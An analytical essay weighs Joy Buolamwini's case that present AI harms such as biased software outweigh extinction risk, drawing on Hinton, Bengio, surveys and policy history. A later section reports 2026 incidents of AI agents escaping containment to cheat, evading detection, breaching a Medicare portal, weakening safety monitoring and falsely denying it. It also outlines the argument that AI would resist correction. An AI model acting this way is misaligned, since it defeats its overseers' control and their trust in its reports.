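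Galtung's test depends on whether a harm was avoidable. An organ-allocation program has to refuse some people because there are too few organs, but it can avoid refusing them for bad reasons. The best evidence she cites concerns this avoidable kind of refusal. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that a program US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help understated how ill Black patients were, because it predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. This was a large, avoidable denial of care, but the figures measure missed help rather than deaths, so they support "harm" better than "kill".

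Buolamwini grants that human gatekeepers are biased too, as a defender of such programs could reply. She writes that society is replacing fallible people with machines that are also flawed "but assumed to be objective", and that the new standard should be higher than the old one. That seems reasonable where software makes many decisions, since one faulty program can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that buys it.

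None of the five steps in her argument depends on superintelligence being impossible. In her book, Buolamwini writes that she does not believe AI systems pose an existential risk by themselves as superintelligent agents, and she treats the leap to sentient machines that destroy humankind as hyperbole. But her case about priorities could hold even if she is wrong about this, at least if the risk were small or distant.

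### X-risk as the risk of being excoded

Interviewers kept asking her about extinction while she promoted the book, and she reinterpreted the question in her answers. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked what she thought of superintelligent AI as a risk to the species, she said she worried about "the x-risk of being excoded", then discussed autonomous weapons and slow death through lack of health care, housing and economic opportunity. The radio programme Fresh Air, in an episode headed *Remembering First Lady Rosalynn Carter* (2023), asked more bluntly whether she feared that AI would destroy humanity. She answered that AI systems could already kill people slowly, and that real harm did not require "superintelligent beings".

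This new meaning of "existential" moves the risk from the species to the individual. A person denied a transplant by a program faces a total threat to their existence, whatever happens to everyone else. The redefinition is an effective way to ask whose survival the word covers, but it doesn't address how likely human extinction is. On that question, a listener would learn only that Buolamwini considers other problems more pressing.

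In an October 2023 interview, she also put her case to the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose founders spent much of that year warning about the race to build more powerful AI. *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023) reports that she challenged technology leaders who call for "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and called some companies hypocritical about bias. According to the episode summary, she named algorithmic bias, discrimination and the concentration of power in technology companies among the most urgent risks. Her concern about concentrated power goes well beyond faulty software, because a company can become too powerful even if its product treats every group alike.

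The disagreement had been sharper in the Rolling Stone feature that August, which profiled Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru alongside three other women who had warned about AI early: Safiya Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Seeta Peña Gangadharan. "People's lives are at stake, but not because of some super intelligent system", Buolamwini told the magazine. She blamed "an overreliance on technical systems". Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than machines outsmarting people and taking over. When the magazine asked him again, he stood by that ranking but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Rolling Stone India's summary, that Hinton was more concerned about "his hypothetical than the present reality", gets his ranking right but omits that he also considered present harms urgent.

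In the same feature, Chowdhury argues that people who fear extinction tend to be rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they look for the biggest problems elsewhere. This might explain why some people notice one danger sooner than another, but it can't show which danger is greater. Buolamwini's five steps do not depend on Chowdhury's argument.

Buolamwini has kept using the phrase "kill us slowly". The podcast episode *The Hidden Biases Built Into Every AI System* opens with the question of whether AI can do this, and a later segment covers existential risk versus systemic harm. According to the episode summary, this means long-term harm that limits opportunities and reinforces inequality, without "one dramatic event".

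### Generative AI, consent and creators

Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, gave her new examples of present harms. *Unmasking AI* describes a hoax phone call in which Jennifer DeStefano heard what seemed to be her daughter sobbing that kidnappers had taken her. The voice was apparently cloned. The book also mentions a Belgian man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot. His widow said he would still be alive if the chatbot had not encouraged him.

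Buolamwini told Fresh Air about a Bloomberg News test of an AI image generator. Requests for highly paid workers, such as architects and chief executives, rarely produced anyone who looked like her. Requests for low-paid workers produced more variety, and requests for drug dealers, terrorists or prison inmates produced too many men of colour. Women were at most 3% of the judges it drew, although by her figure they are about 30% of judges in the United States. A system that copied society would have drawn women about ten times as often. She said she had thought of AI as a mirror but now saw "a kaleidoscope of distortion". Bloomberg tested a model from 2023, so its percentages do not describe the image generators of late 2026.

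Her objection to generative AI starts with the training data. While working on the book and its audio version, she joined the Authors Guild and the National Association of Voice Actors, and she began to argue for creators' rights to consent, compensation, control and credit. She told Syed that she had made this case to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. She also worried about an "apprentice gap", in which AI takes over the dull early work of a profession and beginners may never get the practice they need to become experts. She asked whether we risk living in "the age of the last masters".

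She proposes a severe rule under which companies that build AI on personal data would have to prove they had consent or delete both the data and any models trained on it. On Democracy Now! she said that popular AI systems are built on data taken without consent and on the work of badly paid people who label traumatic material, and that "we need a start-over". As evidence that companies can reverse course, she cites Meta, which deleted more than a billion faceprints around the time it paid $650 million to settle a claim under an Illinois privacy law. This precedent supports her case only partly, because Facebook could operate without its faceprints, while a chatbot company that deleted its model would lose its product.

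### The Biden meeting and the executive order

On 20 June 2023 Buolamwini was one of eight experts at a round table on AI with President Biden at a San Francisco hotel. The White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Franscisco, California* (2023) collects press reports that name several others, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the gene-editing pioneer Jennifer Doudna, the political scientist Rob Reich and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, sat beside Biden. The discussion was private, so the details of what Buolamwini told Biden come from her own account.

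President Biden's science adviser introduced her as the speaker on dangers, but her account of the meeting does not mention extinction. She handed over a photograph of Robert Williams with his daughters and described his arrest. Biden asked whether police had arrested him because he was African American, and she said yes. No one can know that about a single false match, though the racial gap that NIST had found makes her explanation more likely. When Biden asked what he should do, she urged him to stop TSA's face scans on domestic flights and to oppose the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance. She added that Jim Jordan, a conservative Republican, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, had agreed about the technology at her 2019 hearing.

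She told Democracy Now! two days later that she was hopeful because the conversation had centred on real people. She had attended the 2022 launch of the government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and she wanted the government to make it legally binding. Its principles covered safe and effective systems, privacy, protection from discrimination, notice and a human alternative. In August 2023 AJL and four other groups called for discrimination testing in a *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023), which Upturn published.

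Biden signed the order on 30 October. It required AI developers to share safety test results with the government, and it gave the housing department 180 days to draft guidance against discrimination, including in tenant screening. The order thus covered both advanced AI and one of Buolamwini's standard examples. This is some evidence that governments can attend to both, though it doesn't show how much staff and money each received.

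In Marketplace's *Biden's executive order aims to limit the harms of AI* (2023), Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive" but wanted it to go further. She said nobody should have to submit a face scan to reach a government service, and that creators needed her four protections. NetChoice, a technology trade group, had dismissed the order as a "red-tape wish list". She compared that complaint to car makers' resistance to seat belts and traffic lights, neither of which, in her view, had stopped innovation.

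The larger gap was the lack of redress. She told Syed that most discussions of AI governance, not just this order, focused on preventing harm and neglected people who had already been harmed. In her book, she calls for public agencies where victims can seek help and official records of AI incidents so that others can learn from them. Williams had to sue, and he waited more than four years for his settlement.

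She also warned that the order mainly affected federal agencies and areas that depend on federal money, and that the country would ultimately need legislation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this on his own, whereas repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress.

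## The case for worrying about extinction, and where the two sides differ

Buolamwini was answering an extinction warning from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks. The warning's signatories set extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war and did not rank it against biased software. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that addressing the harms people already suffer from AI is crucial. Hendrycks's examples were malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment. He did not mention wrongful arrests or refused loans.

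Hinton told Rolling Stone India that he worried less about AI's present harms than about the threat "to humanity" if digital intelligence replaced people as "the apex intelligence". Part of his disagreement with Buolamwini is about what to count, since he considers harm to the species and she considers harm to individuals.

The argument for existential risk starts from the fact that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, and nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains resources, so a capable enough system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which removes humanity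 without malice, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful atoms. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison with gorillas, which people are driving towards extinction without having set out to kill them.

Bengio had signed the 2019 open letter defending Buolamwini's audit of Amazon, so one person can worry about both present harms and extinction. He used to think superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to cut his estimate to between 5 and 20. When asked whether discussing extinction draws attention from present injustice, he replied that the droughts climate change is already causing don't lead anyone to ignore future sea-level rise. His position has since hardened, and in October 2026 he urged researchers to quit the leading laboratories, writing in *If you prioritize safety, leave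 frontier AI companies* that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable".

### Does "real" mean "more dangerous"?

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. That is 8 million expected deaths. Suppose also that faulty software already kills 10,000 people a year and will do so for ten years, for a total of 100,000 deaths. The hypothetical danger is then 80 times larger, and it stays larger until its probability falls below 1 in 80,000. If "dangerous" means expected harm, Buolamwini's claim that existing systems are more dangerous "because they are real" is wrong on these figures.

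Her claim holds if "dangerous" means "shown to do harm", which is roughly how an auditor would use the word. The calculation also has no force against her if nobody can put a meaningful number on the chance of extinction, and there is something to be said for that view. Bengio offers a formula for the risk from rogue AI, built from four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
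- B: given A, someone deliberately tells such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences prevent the catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D), which also covers catastrophes short of extinction. If A is 50%, B and C are 20% each, and D is 90%, the risk is 1.8%. If D is 99%, it drops to 0.18%. Few people could defend choosing one of those values for D over the other, yet the choice changes the result tenfold. Surveys don't solve this problem, because they summarize guesses. In one that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to outcomes such as extinction at 5%.

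Bengio answers that uncertain does not mean unlikely, and that a plausible scenario with unclear details calls for work on the details. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that wanted less talk of doomsday. It argues, as its title suggests, that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. That seems right up to a point. But without some minimum probability, any imagined extinction scenario could take priority over any hospital program, however small its chance of happening. The argument therefore needs an independent reason to think the chance isn't negligible. Bengio's newer position, that no level of risk is acceptable, leaves no room for weighing severity against probability, and hardly any powerful technology has a risk of exactly zero.

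Even a sound estimate of the danger wouldn't settle priorities, because a legislator also needs to know how much harm a given effort would prevent. A programme that cut the invented 1-in-1,000 risk by 1 percent would save 80,000 expected lives, but no one could observe whether it had done so or had achieved nothing. By contrast, people can count the results of correcting the software a hospital uses to choose patients.

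In a sentence from her book quoted in AIPressRoom's *People shouldn’t pay such a high price for calling out AI harms*, Buolamwini contrasts existing systems with "hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems". The word "sentient" misdescribes her opponents, because the case for existential risk doesn't require a machine to feel anything. Bengio's list of dangerous abilities consists of strategy, persuasion, hacking and the invention of new technology, and he points out that a virus could destroy humanity with no intelligence at all.

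### Attention, money and law

Her claim that extinction talk crowds out present harms is partly about the public, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that part in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

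Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capacity for immediate harm also rose slightly. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051). There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Overall, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

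This is good evidence that individual readers aren't distracted, at least after a single sitting. But Buolamwini's claim was about money and legislators' time. A committee has limited hearings, so it can't prioritize two risks as freely as a participant can rate both highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

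The evidence on those is thinner and harder to interpret. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds that several depend on a causal link nobody has shown. For instance, critics blame extinction talk for hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may in turn have caused the fear. It also grants that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to police themselves could well distract from present harms.

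The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany gave CAN$300 million to LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build trustworthy AI. The grant shows that money has gone to the problem of control. It would support Buolamwini's claim only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on harms like discrimination, which a grant announcement can't show.

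Concern about extinction did not displace present harms as an issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026. In September Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and concern about AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. But candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots, as the law firm WilmerHale recounts in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Voters also sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures. This is consistent with the findings of Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, while jobs, relationships and mental health do raise concern.

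Still, the campaign featured present harms that most households can imagine suffering. Wrongful arrest and biased tenant screening, which are not on WilmerHale's list, affect fewer people, many of them poor, and might have been neglected even without talk of extinction.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits Buolamwini's worry better. Six companies signed the voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. None of these commitments concerns hiring, housing or policing, though an auditor could in principle look at all three. But fear of extinction may not have displaced anything, because an administration that had revoked Biden's order on its first day was unlikely to pursue discrimination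 testing anyway.

### How hypothetical is the danger now?

Public evidence suggests that superintelligence still doesn't exist, but AI has moved closer to it since Buolamwini wrote her book. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the AI evaluation non-profit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and report the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

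These are largely software tasks with checkable answers, and the models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A system that can't judge which experiment is worth running is not about to outwit humanity on its own, but it may still speed up the people building its successor. METR's separate study of Anthropic suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's progress, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

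The incidents of 2026 bear more directly on control. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of containment to cheat on assignments and tried to avoid detection. They also "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified", Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, Fortune reported. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In two other cases agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

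So loss of control over an AI system has already happened, with dates, victims and investigators, as in Robert Williams's arrest. Extinction would require much more. An AI would have to keep operating against people determined to stop it and have some means of killing everyone, and the Medicare breach tested neither. The incidents do support one step of the argument, that systems pursue goals in ways their makers neither intended nor noticed in time. They make it harder to treat the probability of extinction as negligible, but they don't establish what that probability is.

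They also make the two agendas harder to separate. If such an agent exposed a patient's records, the patient would be excoded by Buolamwini's definition and would have grounds for complaint now, whether or not AI ever caused human extinction.

### Holding back a feared model

Buolamwini challenged the companies, arguing that anyone who believed the extinction warning could stop releasing products. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted one, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so much better at hacking than its predecessors. The company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A company can evidently hold back a model it fears. But the delay lasted about two months, the danger was concrete and outsiders could test it,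 and the selected organisations had access to the preview model throughout.

In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which reported that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

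That reply is correct, though it is partly self-serving because it makes the decision to release a model seem less important. If agents can get out of a test environment, a company could pass Buolamwini's test by withholding every model and still create the danger. The decision that matters is whether to train the model in the first place.

Her argument also left out the possibility that a company believes the warning and builds anyway because it expects a less careful rival to get there first. Bengio says American companies reason this way about each other and about China, but he rejects the reasoning. He argues that none of them is prepared to build AI safely, and that their chief executives' actions "are not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He takes the danger far more seriously than Buolamwini does but judges the executives much as she does.

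### Slow killing and slow collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers a way to connect present harms with existential risk. A decisive existential risk is the familiar kind, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up from smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Greenhouse gases build up in a similar way, since each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

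Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated content has made public debate nearly impossible, hijacked household devices attack power grids, and surveillance is almost universal. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these alone, but each weakens the institutions that would deal with the others. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that today's AI could worsen other threats to humanity without becoming superintelligent.

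This resembles Buolamwini's claim that AI can "kill us slowly", and Kasirzadeh cites Gender Shades among her examples of social risk. But Buolamwini treats the death of a patient because a program refused care as a harm in itself, while Kasirzadeh considers such losses existential only if they push society past a threshold. A country could deny care to the same minority for a century and remain stable, which would be structural violence on an enormous scale but not an existential risk under Kasirzadeh's definition.

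Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, and she leaves where the thresholds lie to other work. The scenario shows that a slow path to existential catastrophe is coherent, but it doesn't estimate how likely that path is, so the difficulty of putting numbers on decisive risks applies here too.

### Remedies for both

Bengio argues that the two causes need many of the same tools: regulation, oversight, audits and tests for harm. Independent audits support his argument. Buolamwini could test face classifiers from outside because they were on sale, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the company allows it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A law guaranteeing auditors access and publication, which Buolamwini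 and her colleagues recommended in 2022, would help with both problems. The tests would still differ, because comparing error rates across groups doesn't show whether a model can break into a hospital network.

The public records of failures that Buolamwini calls for in her book would also help both sides. In October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and 400 other scientists asked for an international regulator and for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

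Detroit could compensate Williams, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit will always be too small to deter a catastrophe of that size. Liability could still help earlier, by making each breach expensive enough that companies fix the cause before their systems become more capable. Withdrawing a biased hiring tool ends the harm it does to applicants, but withholding a dangerous model from deployment removes only part of the danger.

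*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should stop drawing a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. Angela Nguyen, a Stanford student who has worked on both sides and reviewed Buolamwini's book, proposes joining the two fields as "sociotechnical safety", starting with safe design. Shared institutions would still have to divide their staff between the two, so the disagreement would continue inside them.

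Buolamwini's rule on consent to training data may be the measure with the widest reach, though she proposed it for a different purpose. It would probably force the leading laboratories to give up their most powerful systems, including any that their own employees fear.
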